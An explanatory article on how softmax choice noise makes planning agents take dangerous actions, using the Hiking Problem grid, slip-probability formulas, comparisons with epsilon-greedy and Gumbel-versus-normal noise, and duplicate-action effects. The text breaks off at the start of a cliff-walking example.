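# Softmax action noise in planning agents, and how it leads to dangerous steps

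## A hiker, a steep hill and a noisy choice rule

A planning agent is a person, robot or program that works out where its possible actions lead and chooses among them by how good it expects the results to be. Many models of such agents add noise at the last step. The agent values every action, then draws one at random, with better actions more probable than worse ones. The most common way to set the probabilities is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann or logit choice. An agent that follows it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another. If one of the others is a step off a path and down a slope, the agent has some chance of an accident that it foresaw and did not want.

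A small example called the Hiking Problem contains all the parts. Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan set it out in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook whose chapter on the problem dates from 2016. A hiker starts near two peaks, West and East, which offer different views. To the south lies a steep hill. Falling down it would injure the hiker, painfully but not fatally, and end the hike early. The world is a grid of five squares by five:

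```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  .  .
.  #  W  #  E
S  .  .  .  .
H  H  H  H  H
```

S is the start, W and E are the west and east peaks, and H marks the hill, which fills the bottom row. The hiker moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot enter squares marked #. The east peak is worth 10, the west peak 1 and any hill square −10, and the hike ends when the hiker reaches any of these. Each move also subtracts 0.1 from the total, because the hiker prefers a short walk.

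Two routes lead to East. The short one runs along the row just above the hill, four squares to the right and then one up. The long one climbs the left-hand column, crosses the upper part of the grid and comes down on East from above. Adding up the numbers gives each walk a total:

| Walk | Moves | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Short route to East | 5 | 9.5 |
| Long route to East | 9 | 9.1 |
| Short route to West | 3 | 0.7 |
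| Long route to West | 7 | 0.3 |
| Straight down onto the hill | 1 | −10.1 |

The short route to East is the best walk by only 0.4, and it runs beside the hill almost the whole way. At each of its five decisions, the action "down" leads onto the hill. An exposure is a decision at which a dangerous action is available, so the short route has five exposures, while the long route has only one, at the start. A hiker who walks the short route safely has produced a near miss, which is a stretch of behaviour that comes within one wrong action of a hazard without entering it.

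### The problem as a Markov decision process

A state describes the agent's situation, which here is the hiker's square and the time left. An action is one of the moves. Utility is a number for how much the agent likes or dislikes being in a state, such as 10 for East and −0.1 for an ordinary square. A transition function gives the state that follows a given action in a given state, or the probabilities of the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain.

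The states, actions, transition function and utilities make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the hiker reached the current square.

The expected utility of an action is the average total that the agent will collect from now to the end of the hike if it takes that action. Evans and colleagues define it by a recursion:

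EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′)

The current state is s, the action is a, the next state is s′, and the agent's next action is a′. The average is over the uncertainty in s′ and a′. If the hiker never errs, expected utility is easy to compute by working backwards from East. On the square directly below East, moving up loses 0.1 utility and then gains 10, so its expected utility is 9.9. One square to the left, moving right has an expected utility of 9.8. Three squares further back, at the start, moving right has an expected utility of 9.5, which matches the total in the table.

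For a hiker who always chooses the best action, the expected utilities at the start are 9.5 for "right", 9.1 for "up" and −10.1 for "down". The gap Δ, which is the expected utility of the best action minus that of the dangerous one, is 19.6. A noisy hiker's expected utilities also account for its own later mistakes, because a′ in the recursion is the action the agent will actually take.

A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, for every amount of time remaining. Unlike an everyday plan, it includes squares the agent never intends to visit. A perfect chooser's policy on the short route is "right" on the first four squares and "up" on the fifth, but it also has an entry for the top right-hand corner. For a noisy agent, each entry gives the probability of each action.

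### The softmax rule

The softmax rule supplies those probabilities. In state s the agent takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(α × EU(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(α × EU(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b open to the agent in s. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another leaves

P(a) ÷ P(b) = exp(α × (EU(s, a) − EU(s, b)))

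so only differences in expected utility count. Adding 100 to the value of every action would change nothing.

The precision α sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. With α = 0, every exponential equals 1 and the agent chooses at random, so the hiker would be as likely to step onto the hill as along the path. As α grows, the best action becomes more likely, and at α = infinity the agent always takes it. For any value in between, every action has a nonzero probability, however bad it is.

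Evans and colleagues introduce the rule with a simpler choice between two restaurants. A meal can be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for an expected utility of 3.2. The French restaurant serves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, for an expected utility of 5.3, which is 2.1 higher. At α = 1, a softmax diner picks the French restaurant about 89% of the time. At α = 0.1 this falls to 55%, and at α = 10 the diner picks the Italian restaurant less than once in a billion visits.

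The book calls α the "noise parameter", although a larger α means less noise. The hiker with α = 1000 has almost no noise in its choices, while a later chapter describes an agent with α = 10 as having high softmax noise. Other authors write β for the same quantity, or use its inverse, 1/α, called temperature, where a higher value means noisier choices.

Under this rule, the more the hiker would lose by an error, the less likely the error is. In the figures above for the start square, the hiker loses 0.4 by going up and 19.6 by going down. Going up is therefore the more likely mistake at any α above 0, only slightly when α is close to 0 and overwhelmingly when α is large. A lapse, by contrast, is an error whose probability does not depend on how much the hiker loses. For example, a hiker might look at a phone on one step in a hundred and wander in a random direction.

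### Noise in the choice and noise in the ground

On dry ground every move leads where the hiker intends, so the risk of falling comes entirely from the choice of action. Evans and colleagues then add wet, windy weather, which gives the hiker a fixed probability at each step, 0.1 in their main example, of moving at right angles to the intended direction. This randomness in the outcome of an action is called transition noise. They concede that fixed, independent probabilities are unrealistic, since a place that is slippery now will probably be slippery a moment later, but the assumption is simple and keeps the problem Markov.

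Transition noise is part of the environment, and a good planner takes it into account. A hiker who moves right along the row above the hill may slide down onto it, while one who moves up from the start can only slide sideways. With a sliding probability of 0.1, the hiker whose choices are nearly noiseless changes its first move from "right" to "up".

Choice noise is a property of the agent. Two hikers with the same utilities on the same ground can differ only in α, and one will make more mistakes than the other. The two kinds of noise also lead to different plans, and in the Hiking Problem choice noise has little effect on the route.

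The hiker can fall on wet ground without having made an error. Suppose the sliding probability is 0.01 and the hiker is in a hurry, so each move carries a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1. The short route saves four moves, which avoids a total penalty of 4. Its four moves to the right carry at most a 4% chance of a fall, and a fall loses at most about 20 (the difference between East and the hill), so the expected loss from falling is at most 0.8. The hiker is therefore right to take the short route, and if it slides down the hill, the fall is the result of a deliberate risk.

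A slip is a dangerous action that the agent takes because of choice noise, even though its utilities rank it low. For example, the hiker is on firm ground and "down" is by far its worst option, but the random draw selects "down".

A hiker may also step onto the hill because they want to be there. One of the book's exercises asks the reader to choose utilities that make the hiker as likely as possible to end on a particular hill square, and the solution noted in its source text gives the hill a higher utility than the alternatives. On dry ground, this hiker takes exactly the same step as one who chooses it by mistake because of softmax noise. On wet ground, an onlooker who sees only positions cannot be sure that the hiker chose "down", since a slide would look the same.

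### Why modellers assume a noisy chooser

Evans and colleagues build errors into their model of the agent because they want to learn what people want by watching what they choose. They would have no reason to include errors if they only wanted to find the best route. Learning what people want from their choices is called reward inference, inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning. For each set of utilities the person might have, the observer uses the model to work out how probable the observed actions would be, and then favours the sets that make them probable. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, proposed a computational account of this kind to explain how people infer one another's goals and desires from their actions.

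A model that assumes people always choose the best action is poor for inferring their utilities from what they do. It gives every other action probability zero, so a single careless step by a real person would permanently rule out that person's true utilities. The softmax rule avoids this because it gives every action a probability above zero. The formula is also simple, and psychologists have tested it on human choices. Its probabilities change smoothly as the utilities change, so a computer can use gradients to search for the best-fitting utilities.

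We can also use the softmax rule to infer utilities from how often someone makes each choice. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) consider a woman who goes to one bar 55% of the time and to another 45%. If she is a softmax chooser with α = 1, the first bar's utility to her must be about 0.2 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 55/45.

Tolpin and Dobkin reject the usual reading of that result, in which the 45% are mistakes. In their view, she could go to the first bar every time, but she likes company and loud music on some evenings and a quiet book on others, so holding her to the "optimal" bar would make her less happy. They conclude that varied behaviour can be optimal and that modellers should describe preferences as probabilities from the outset. The argument is persuasive for bars and breakfasts but much weaker for the hill, since it is hard to imagine a hiker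 who wants to fall occasionally. It does show that the rule only describes how often an agent does things, and that calling the rarer actions *errors* is a further assumption that needs support from outside the formula.

Evans and colleagues also point out that softmax noise models only random deviations. That may suit a task like throwing a ball, but people also make systematic errors. Their example is a smoker who wants to quit and knows the risks but still smokes every day. A model that treats each cigarette as a random error fails to capture how predictable the smoking is.

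### Where the rule comes from

The rule reached planning agents from psychology by way of economics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that when people choose between two things, the value they place on each varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and they take whichever seems better at the time. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about the choices themselves, "independence from irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when others are added. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) explains that each option must then have a positive number attached to it, and that people choose the option in proportion to that number. Setting the number to exp(α × expected utility) gives the softmax rule.

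The economist Daniel McFadden made this into a working statistical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper from November 1972 that was published in 1974. He later recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. His version also joined the two older ideas. Suppose that independent random errors, all drawn from the same distribution, disturb the utilities of the options, and the chooser then takes the option with the highest resulting utility. The choices follow Luce's formula exactly when the errors have one particular distribution, in which the probability of an error below y is exp(−exp(−y)). On this reading, the noisy hiker always picks the option that has the highest value at that moment, but random errors have temporarily distorted the values.

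*An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2021) considers options with several measurable attributes and assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen. It shows that four conditions are then necessary and sufficient for McFadden's form. One of them is Luce's axiom, the one with a well-known counterexample.

McFadden illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles. People are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, one would expect half of them still to take the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles. Luce's formula gives each of the three options a third, so the pony's share falls merely because the bicycle comes in a second colour. The same problem can arise beside the hill. If the hiker could also move diagonally, three different moves would lead down from most squares of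 the short route. The softmax rule would count each of them as a separate chance to fall, although for the hiker they are all the same mistake.

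## How likely a dangerous step is

Suppose that an agent on a path has two possible actions, one that continues along the path and one that leads into a hazard, with a gap of Δ between them. Under the softmax rule, the odds of the dangerous action against the safe one are exp(−αΔ) to 1. Turning the odds into a probability gives the slip formula:

p = exp(−αΔ) ÷ (1 + exp(−αΔ)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(αΔ))

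The probability of a dangerous step depends on the precision α and the gap Δ only through their product αΔ, so doubling either one has the same effect. At αΔ = 0 the probability is one half. When αΔ is above about 3, the probability is close to exp(−αΔ), so each further unit of αΔ divides it by about 2.7.

The Hiking Problem has a gap of nearly 20, which gives a slip probability of about three in a billion at α = 1, too small for a convenient example. An easier example is a milder path with a gap of 5 and four exposures, where a fall ends the walk. All the figures for this path are calculated from the formula rather than observed in an agent.

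### Four exposures in a row

The agent gets past one exposure safely with probability 1 − p. If it makes a fresh random draw each time, it gets past all four with probability (1 − p)⁴, so the chance of a fall somewhere on the walk is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

| Precision α | Slip probability per exposure | Chance of a fall in four exposures | Exposures for an even chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.02% | about 15,300 |
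| 1 | 0.0067 | 2.7% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 27% | 9 |

From the top row to the bottom row, precision, α, falls by a factor of four and the risk of the walk rises by a factor of nearly 1,500. A small error in α therefore leads to a large error in the estimated risk.

The number of exposures matters much less. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of exposures times p, so the αΔ required to keep it below a given level grows only with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The agent needs a precision of about 1.2 to keep the risk of the walk below 1%, and about 2.6 to keep the risk over 4,000 exposures below 1%.

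Gaps on real paths differ in size, so the chance of a safe walk is the product of the chances of staying on the path at each step. The smallest gap usually accounts for most of the risk. If the fourth gap were 2 instead of 5, the agent at α = 1 would slip there with probability 0.12, and the risk of the whole walk would rise from 2.7% to about 14%. A gap can be small because the hazard is mild or because the agent expects to do badly even if it stays on the path.

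The multiplication also assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose instead that one random disturbance, such as a bad mood, lasts for the whole walk and tilts all four choices the same way. Then an agent that gets past the first exposure gets past the rest, and the risk at α = 1 is 0.67% instead of 2.7%.

With more than two actions, the slip formula gains some terms:

p = exp(−αΔ) ÷ (1 + exp(−αΔ) + Σ exp(−αd))

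The sum runs over the remaining actions, and d is how far each one falls short of the best. Each extra action adds to the denominator, so a given dangerous action is most likely when the best action is the only alternative. A second, equally good path would lower the probability of a slip at α = 1 from 0.67% to 0.34%.

### The average loss from a hazard

A slip costs the agent Δ, so its expected loss per exposure is Δ times the slip probability:

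expected loss = Δ ÷ (1 + exp(αΔ))

A wider gap makes a slip more costly but also less likely. At α = 1 the two effects combine as follows.

| Gap Δ | Slip probability | Expected loss per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 |

With x = αΔ, the expected loss is 1/α times x ÷ (1 + exp(x)). It peaks where its slope is zero, which requires 1 + exp(x) = x exp(x), or x ≈ 1.28. At that point the fraction equals exp(−x), or about 0.28. An agent that follows the softmax rule with two actions therefore loses at most about 0.28/α per exposure on average, however bad the hazard.

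Beyond the peak, this agent's average loss falls as the hazard gets worse, because the probability of taking the dangerous step shrinks exponentially while the loss from it grows only in proportion to the gap. At α = 1, the average loss per exposure to a hazard with a gap of 10 is about one six-hundredth of the loss at the peak. This result is also calculated from the softmax formula, and it holds only as far as the formula does.

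The maximum expected loss rises slowly with the number of inferior actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an upper limit for a sequence of decisions, which reduces to ln(m)/α for one decision among m actions. With four actions this limit is 1.39/α, while the exact worst case, in which the three inferior actions are all equally bad, is 0.60/α. With a thousand equally bad actions, the exact worst case is still only 4.4/α. The expected loss also stays above zero at any finite precision. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) proves a lower limit, which for a single decision with widest gap Δ is Δ ÷ (m × exp(αΔ)). For the example path at α = 1, this lower limit is half the actual expected loss.

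The ceiling applies only to losses in the agent's own utility. If a fall also hurts someone else, or the agent underestimates the danger, the average harm is the true harm times p, and p still depends on what the agent believes it would lose. For example, suppose an agent with α = 1 expects to lose 1 unit from a fall that actually does 1,000 units of harm. It slips 27% of the time and does an average of 269 units of harm per exposure.

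### The noise behind the formula

The random errors in McFadden's reading of the rule, which fall below y with probability exp(−exp(−y)), follow what is called the Gumbel distribution.

The proof that they produce softmax choice is short. Let vᵢ be α times the expected utility of action i. Multiplying every utility by α does not change which action is best. Add an independent Gumbel error to each vᵢ. Action i wins with a total of y if its own error is y − vᵢ and every other total is below y. Multiplying the probability density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

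exp(vᵢ − y) × exp(−S × exp(−y)), where S = Σ exp(vⱼ) over all the actions

Integrating over every possible y, with the substitution t = exp(−y), leaves exp(vᵢ) ÷ S, which is the softmax probability.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains the same fact as a race. At a poster session, 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour at random times, so the first visitor is a student with probability 0.8. The negative logarithm of each waiting time is a Gumbel variable centred on the logarithm of the arrival rate, and the first arrival has the highest value. On the example path at α = 1, "continue" arrives about 148 times as often as "step off". The review also shows that multiplying the noise by some factor multiplies the temperature by the same factor, so an agent with α = 0.5 has errors twice as large as one with α = 1.

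With two actions, the agent slips when the error on the dangerous action exceeds the error on the safe one by more than the gap. The slip probability is therefore a tail probability of the difference between the two errors. For Gumbel errors, each extra unit of αΔ divides this probability by about 2.7, however large αΔ already is. For normal errors, each extra unit divides it by a larger factor than the last. The table compares the two cases at α = 1, with the same standard deviation for both kinds of error.

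| Gap Δ | Slip probability, Gumbel noise (softmax) | Slip probability, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0029 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00000002 |

The columns are close for gaps up to 3, where an agent errs often enough for an experimenter to count the errors, but at a gap of 10 they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. An experimenter would usually also fit the spread of the normal noise to the data. The best fit brings the two curves within about one percentage point of each other at every gap, but it lowers the normal estimate at a gap of 10 further, to about two in a billion.

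Ordinary choices hardly test the part of the softmax curve that matters for rare accidents. At a gap of 10, an experimenter would have to record about 66,000 exposures without a slip to reject the softmax probability at the usual 5% level. In practice, someone who quotes such a probability has usually fitted α to small mistakes and used the formula to extrapolate to large ones.

The extrapolation can be traced to Luce's axiom, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In Pitis's version of the argument, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their utilities. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c. If better actions must also be more likely, the odds can only be an exponential function of the utility difference. Each step of 1 in utility divides the odds by about 2.7, so ten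 steps divide them by about 22,000. The softmax tail therefore follows if the axiom holds for large utility gaps as well as small ones.

The argument needs at least three actions. Pitis points out that with only two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom, including the one from normal noise. For three or more actions, Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott. If the errors are independent and all have the same distribution, the axiom holds only when that distribution is Gumbel. Normal noise is also less convenient to work with, since *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that it gives no closed formula for the probabilities when there are many actions, but convenience is a poor reason to believe that the errors have a Gumbel tail.

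A better reason applies to planning agents in particular. A planner values an action by its best continuation, so it takes the maximum of many uncertain estimates. For many kinds of noise, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. Pitis suggests this as a possible foundation for the softmax rule, but adds that someone would still have to justify the noise model and show how errors carry over from one step of the plan to the next. For now, the argument makes the softmax tail plausible for some planners but doesn't determine the slip probability of any of them.

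### Errors that ignore their cost

The probability of a lapse, by contrast, stays the same however wide the gap becomes. The standard model in machine learning is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all m actions. It therefore takes any given dangerous action with probability ε/m.

An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 and two actions has a slip probability of 0.005, whether the gap is 1 or 1,000. A softmax agent with α = 1 is more likely to slip than the epsilon-greedy agent at gaps below about 5.3, and less likely at larger gaps. The epsilon-greedy agent's expected loss is εΔ/m, where Δ is the gap and m is the number of actions, so it grows without limit in proportion to the severity of the hazard.

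Rare lapses can cause nearly all the serious accidents of an agent that otherwise follows the softmax rule. On the example path at α = 2, softmax noise alone gives a 0.02% chance of a fall. If the agent is also distracted on one step in a thousand and then picks at random between its two actions, the chance rises to about 0.22%, and distraction causes more than nine in ten falls. Data on small mistakes would barely show a lapse rate this low, so the fitted α would look fine, but the estimated chance of a fall would be too low by a factor of twelve.

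Epsilon-greedy choice also violates Luce's axiom, as Pitis notes in a comparison of such rules. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.01 can either take a slightly muddy path or walk off a cliff, and prefers the path. It takes the path 99.5% of the time and walks off the cliff 0.5% of the time, odds of 199 to 1. If a third action becomes available that is better than both, the agent chooses the path and the cliff equally often, about 0.33% of the time each, though neither has changed. This happens because epsilon-greedy choice doesn't distinguish between actions that aren't the best available.

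Game theorists model mistakes in two ways that differ in the same respect. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a test for equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The test assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, called trembles, so every action has some small positive probability. An equilibrium passes if it survives as the probability of trembling shrinks towards zero. Selten set no rule about which mistakes are more common, so a ruinous mistake can be as likely as a trivial one, or even more likely.

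Roger Myerson added such a rule in 1978 and called the result proper equilibrium. If one action is worse for a player than another, the player takes it at most ε times as often, where ε again shrinks to zero. Worse mistakes are rarer, as they are under softmax choice, but the limit depends only on how the actions rank, so it is the same for a slightly worse action as for a catastrophically worse one. Under softmax choice, the size of the difference also matters. An agent with α = 1 takes an action with utility −6 about 0.37 times as often as one with utility −5, and an action with utility −10 only 0.0067 times as often as the one with utility −5.

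Selten and Myerson used trembles, which are small probabilities of mistakes, to rule out implausible equilibria, and both let those probabilities go to zero. Their work therefore doesn't estimate how often a real agent makes mistakes. It does show that assuming agents sometimes make mistakes is separate from assuming they make worse mistakes less often. Using the softmax rule to judge a hazard requires both assumptions, plus a third about how quickly mistakes become rarer as they get worse.

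### Counting the same mistake several times

A modeller can also change the slip probability without changing anything about the agent or the hazard. If k actions all lead into the same hazard, each with the same gap, and the agent has one safe alternative, the total probability of entering it is

P = k ÷ (k + exp(αΔ))

At α = 1 and Δ = 5, the chance of a dangerous step is 0.67% with one way down, 2.0% with three and 6.3% with ten. With three ways down at each of the four exposures, the risk of the walk rises from 2.7% to 7.7%. Having k copies of the dangerous action has the same effect as narrowing the gap by ln(k)/α. Extra copies of the safe action lower the risk, so a modeller could make a path look safer by splitting "continue" into "continue, left foot first" and "continue, right foot first".

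The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and McFadden's example of a pony and two bicycles illustrates the same problem. In a recent version from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the other response about 9%.

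Adding copies of the dangerous action raises the total chance of a dangerous step because each copy gets its own random error, so three copies have three chances to look better than the path. Independent normal noise would have the same effect. If the copies shared a single error, they would rise and fall together and the total would stay at 0.67%. Separate errors are appropriate if the agent misjudges each way down separately, perhaps because each looks different in poor light, but a shared error is appropriate if the agent errs only about whether to leave the path.

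A modeller can count the copies as one mistake by using the nested logit model, which McFadden published in 1978. It sorts similar actions into groups, called nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an action within it, with a separate precision for each choice. If the three ways down are in one nest, and the precision is 1 between nests and 10 within them, the total slip probability is about 0.75%, close to the figure for a single way down. If the two precisions are equal, the model reduces to ordinary softmax choice and gives 2.0% again.

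Nests require someone to decide in advance which actions belong together. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) replaces that decision with a measure of similarity. It studies robots that predict human movements, where the options are whole routes with no clear boundaries between neighbouring ones. Its model, LESS, divides each route's softmax weight by the density of routes with similar features. Three identical ways down each have a density of three, so each one's weight falls to a third and their combined probability returns to 0.67%.

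Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same routes plus two more on the right, which matched the original right-hand route in length and number of turns. Softmax choice predicts that the left route's share should fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. In the second group, 41% chose the left route, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

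The study detected no difference between people's choices and LESS's predictions, but with only 37 people, this is weak support for LESS. Bobu and colleagues also found that people favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. Every route counted in the comparison was safe and equally short, so the study is evidence that people group similar options in ordinary choices. It did not test whether people make a dangerous mistake more often when there are more ways to make it.

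The prediction from LESS also depends on which features define similarity. If the ways down differ in a feature that matters to the walker, such as steepness, they count as less similar, and the prediction moves back towards that of softmax.

Repeated exposures are also a kind of duplication. The example path has one way to finish safely and four ways to fall, one at each exposure. Applying the softmax rule once to whole walks instead of single steps, and treating each fall as 5 worse than the safe walk, gives a risk of 4 ÷ (4 + exp(5)), or 2.6%, almost the same as the 2.7% from four separate decisions. Cutting every step into two half-steps, each with the same gap of 5, doubles the number of ways to fall and raises the risk to 5.2%, although the hill and the agent's utilities are the same. A value of α fitted to full steps will therefore overstate the danger when applied to half-steps.

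## Simulated walkers beside a hazard

The slip formula covers a single decision. A simulated agent makes a series of decisions, and its noise affects where it goes as well as whether it falls. An agent that allows for its own errors may also choose a different route from one that doesn't.

### The noisy hiker

In the Hiking Problem, a hiker with almost no choice noise takes the short route on dry ground and the long one in wet weather. Adding more noise hardly changes its plan. Evans and colleagues compare the softmax hiker to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but "pulls themself together" when the stakes are high.

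The hiker's precision is the same on every square, including those at the edge, and only the gap between the values of its actions changes. The long route is worth 0.4 less than the short one, but a hiker who has gone up one square can come back down and take the short route. At the start square, going up instead of right therefore loses only 0.2, while going down, onto the hill, loses 19.6. With α = 1, and assuming no later mistakes, the hiker goes right 55% of the time, up 45% of the time and down about once in 590 million times.

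The book gives no fall rates to support its remark. The program printed beside the remark sets α to 1 but leaves the sliding probability at 0.1, so running it shows both kinds of noise at once. The case for the remark is the arithmetic above, which depends on a gap of nearly 20.

### Dithering

Noise also makes the hiker step back. On the row above the hill, a step back loses 0.1 for the move itself and another 0.1 for the move that makes up the lost ground. With α = 1, a loss of 0.2 barely affects the choice, so the hiker steps forward only 55% of the time and back 45%. It therefore spends longer moving back and forth along the edge, and each extra decision there is another chance of a dangerous step.

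To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the hiker must cover the five squares of the short route, has no time limit and never falls. It can only step forward or back, and only forward from the start square. A hiker that never turned back would make five decisions.

| Precision α | Average number of decisions beside the hill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 18.7 |
| 0 | 25 |

At α = 1 the hiker has nearly four times as many exposures as expected from the map. Its chance of falling down the real hill is still below one in ten million because the gap is wide. The noise mainly wastes time, adding nearly 14 moves and lowering utility by about 1.4.

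Dithering is more serious beside a milder hazard. The earlier example path had four exposures, a gap of 5 and a 2.7% chance of a fall at α = 1. If the agent can also step back for a penalty of 0.2, its average number of decisions rises from 4 to about 12.7 and the chance of a fall doubles to 5.4%. The risk rises by a smaller factor than the number of decisions because stepping back is safe and takes nearly half the probability on most squares. This lowers the chance of a slip at each decision on those squares from 0.67% to 0.37%.

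The book gives the hiker 12 or 13 time steps, and this deadline limits how much the hiker goes back and forth. When there is only just enough time left to reach East, a step back loses most of the 10 that East is worth, so the hiker almost never takes one. Evans and colleagues let the hiker turn back in this problem but forbid it in later grid examples. That choice changes the number of exposures to the hazard and therefore the risk.

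### Three ways to plan with noisy choices

How a noisy agent values a route depends on what it assumes about its own later choices. In all three planners below, the expected utility of an action is

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in the next state, and the agent then chooses by the softmax rule. The planners differ only in how they compute V.

An overconfident planner assumes that it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, so it values a state by the best action there:

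V(s) = max EU(s, b)

A self-aware planner knows that it will go on choosing noisily. It averages over the actions it will actually take, where P(b) is the softmax probability of action b:

V(s) = Σ P(b) × EU(s, b)

The book uses this recursion for the hiker. Codec Lab's *Sequential Decision Making*, a programming tutorial, sets out the same equations for an agent with limited time. The value is zero when no time is left, and the agent works backwards from there.

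An entropy-regularised planner treats randomness as something worth having:

V(s) = (1/α) × ln Σ exp(α × EU(s, b))

The right-hand side, known as log-sum-exp, equals the self-aware planner's average plus 1/α times the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and ln(m) if it chooses among m actions with equal probability. A planner that uses log-sum-exp therefore gets a bonus for spreading its probability over several actions.

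At a single exposure with α = 1, if continuing along the path is worth 0, the three planners value the state as follows.

| Planner | Dangerous action worth −1.28 | Dangerous action worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 | 0 |
| Self-aware | −0.28 | −0.033 |
| Entropy-regularised | +0.25 | +0.0067 |

The overconfident planner ignores the hazard. The self-aware planner subtracts the average loss caused by its own slips. The entropy-regularised planner treats a mild hazard as slightly attractive because it adds another available action.

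A similar distinction comes up for agents whose preferences change over time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, models people who give in to a nearby temptation that they would have rejected from a distance. Its "Naive" agent mispredicts its own later choices, while its "Sophisticated" agent predicts them correctly and so can avoid walking past the temptation. Similarly, a self-aware planner can keep away from a hazard because it predicts its own action noise.

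Self-awareness also reduces dithering. On the five squares above the hill at α = 1, a self-aware hiker makes about 12.8 decisions on average, compared with 18.7 for an overconfident one. The self-aware hiker's planning accounts for the several moves it will probably take to regain each lost square, so it rates a step back as worse than the overconfident hiker does.

### The edge or the detour

Suppose an agent with α = 1 must choose between a path along an edge and a detour. The edge path has four more exposures, and the detour has a walking penalty that is 0.4 higher. The hiker's short and long routes to East differ by the same amounts, but here the gap can vary.

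The overconfident planner prefers the edge by 0.4 whatever the hazard. The self-aware planner weighs that 0.4 against its expected loss from slipping, which is the gap multiplied by the chance of falling during the four exposures.

| Gap Δ | Chance of a fall on the edge | Expected loss on the edge | Self-aware planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | 0.27 | edge |
| 1.28 | 63% | 0.80 | detour |
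| 3 | 18% | 0.53 | detour |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.13 | edge |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.002 | edge |

The self-aware planner assigns the detour a higher value than the path along the hazard's edge only when the gap is between about 0.5 and 3.5. Below that range, a slip does too little harm to justify the detour, and above it, a slip is too unlikely. The detour therefore has the higher value at a gap of 1.28, but the edge path does when the hazard is nearly four times worse.

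This explains why choice noise hardly changes the hiker's plan. With a gap of 19.6, four exposures at α = 1 lower the hiker's expected utility by less than a millionth of a unit, so the short route keeps nearly all of its 0.4 advantage. The detour becomes better only when α falls below about 0.27, where the hiker would step back almost as often as forward.

The agent's choice between the two routes is also noisy. With a gap of 1.28, the detour is better by 0.4, so the agent takes it only 60% of the time. With a gap of 5, the edge is better by 0.27, so the agent takes it 57% of the time. An observer would need to watch dozens of walks to tell a self-aware planner from an overconfident one.

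For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the detour has no hazards, the agent never turns back, and the gap is the same at all four exposures. A self-aware planner's gap would actually be smaller early in the walk, because it already expects to slip later and so has less to lose by slipping now. The smaller gap makes an early slip more likely. If the fall is always 1.28 worse than a safe finish, this feedback raises the chance of a fall from 63% to 76% and the expected loss from 0.80 to 0.97. If the fall is 5 worse, the expected loss rises only from 0.13 to 0.14. The preferred routes stay the same, but the self-aware planner is more likely to fall than the overconfident one if both end up on the edge of the mild hazard.

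### Cliff walking

The best-known simulation of this kind is Example 6.6 in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent must cross a grid of 4 rows by 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff fills the ten squares in between. UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) gives the usual settings. Every move earns a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it makes a random move on a tenth of its turns. *LEARN_CW* (Weatherwax, 2007), a program that reproduces the experiment, uses the same ε and weights later and immediate rewards equally.

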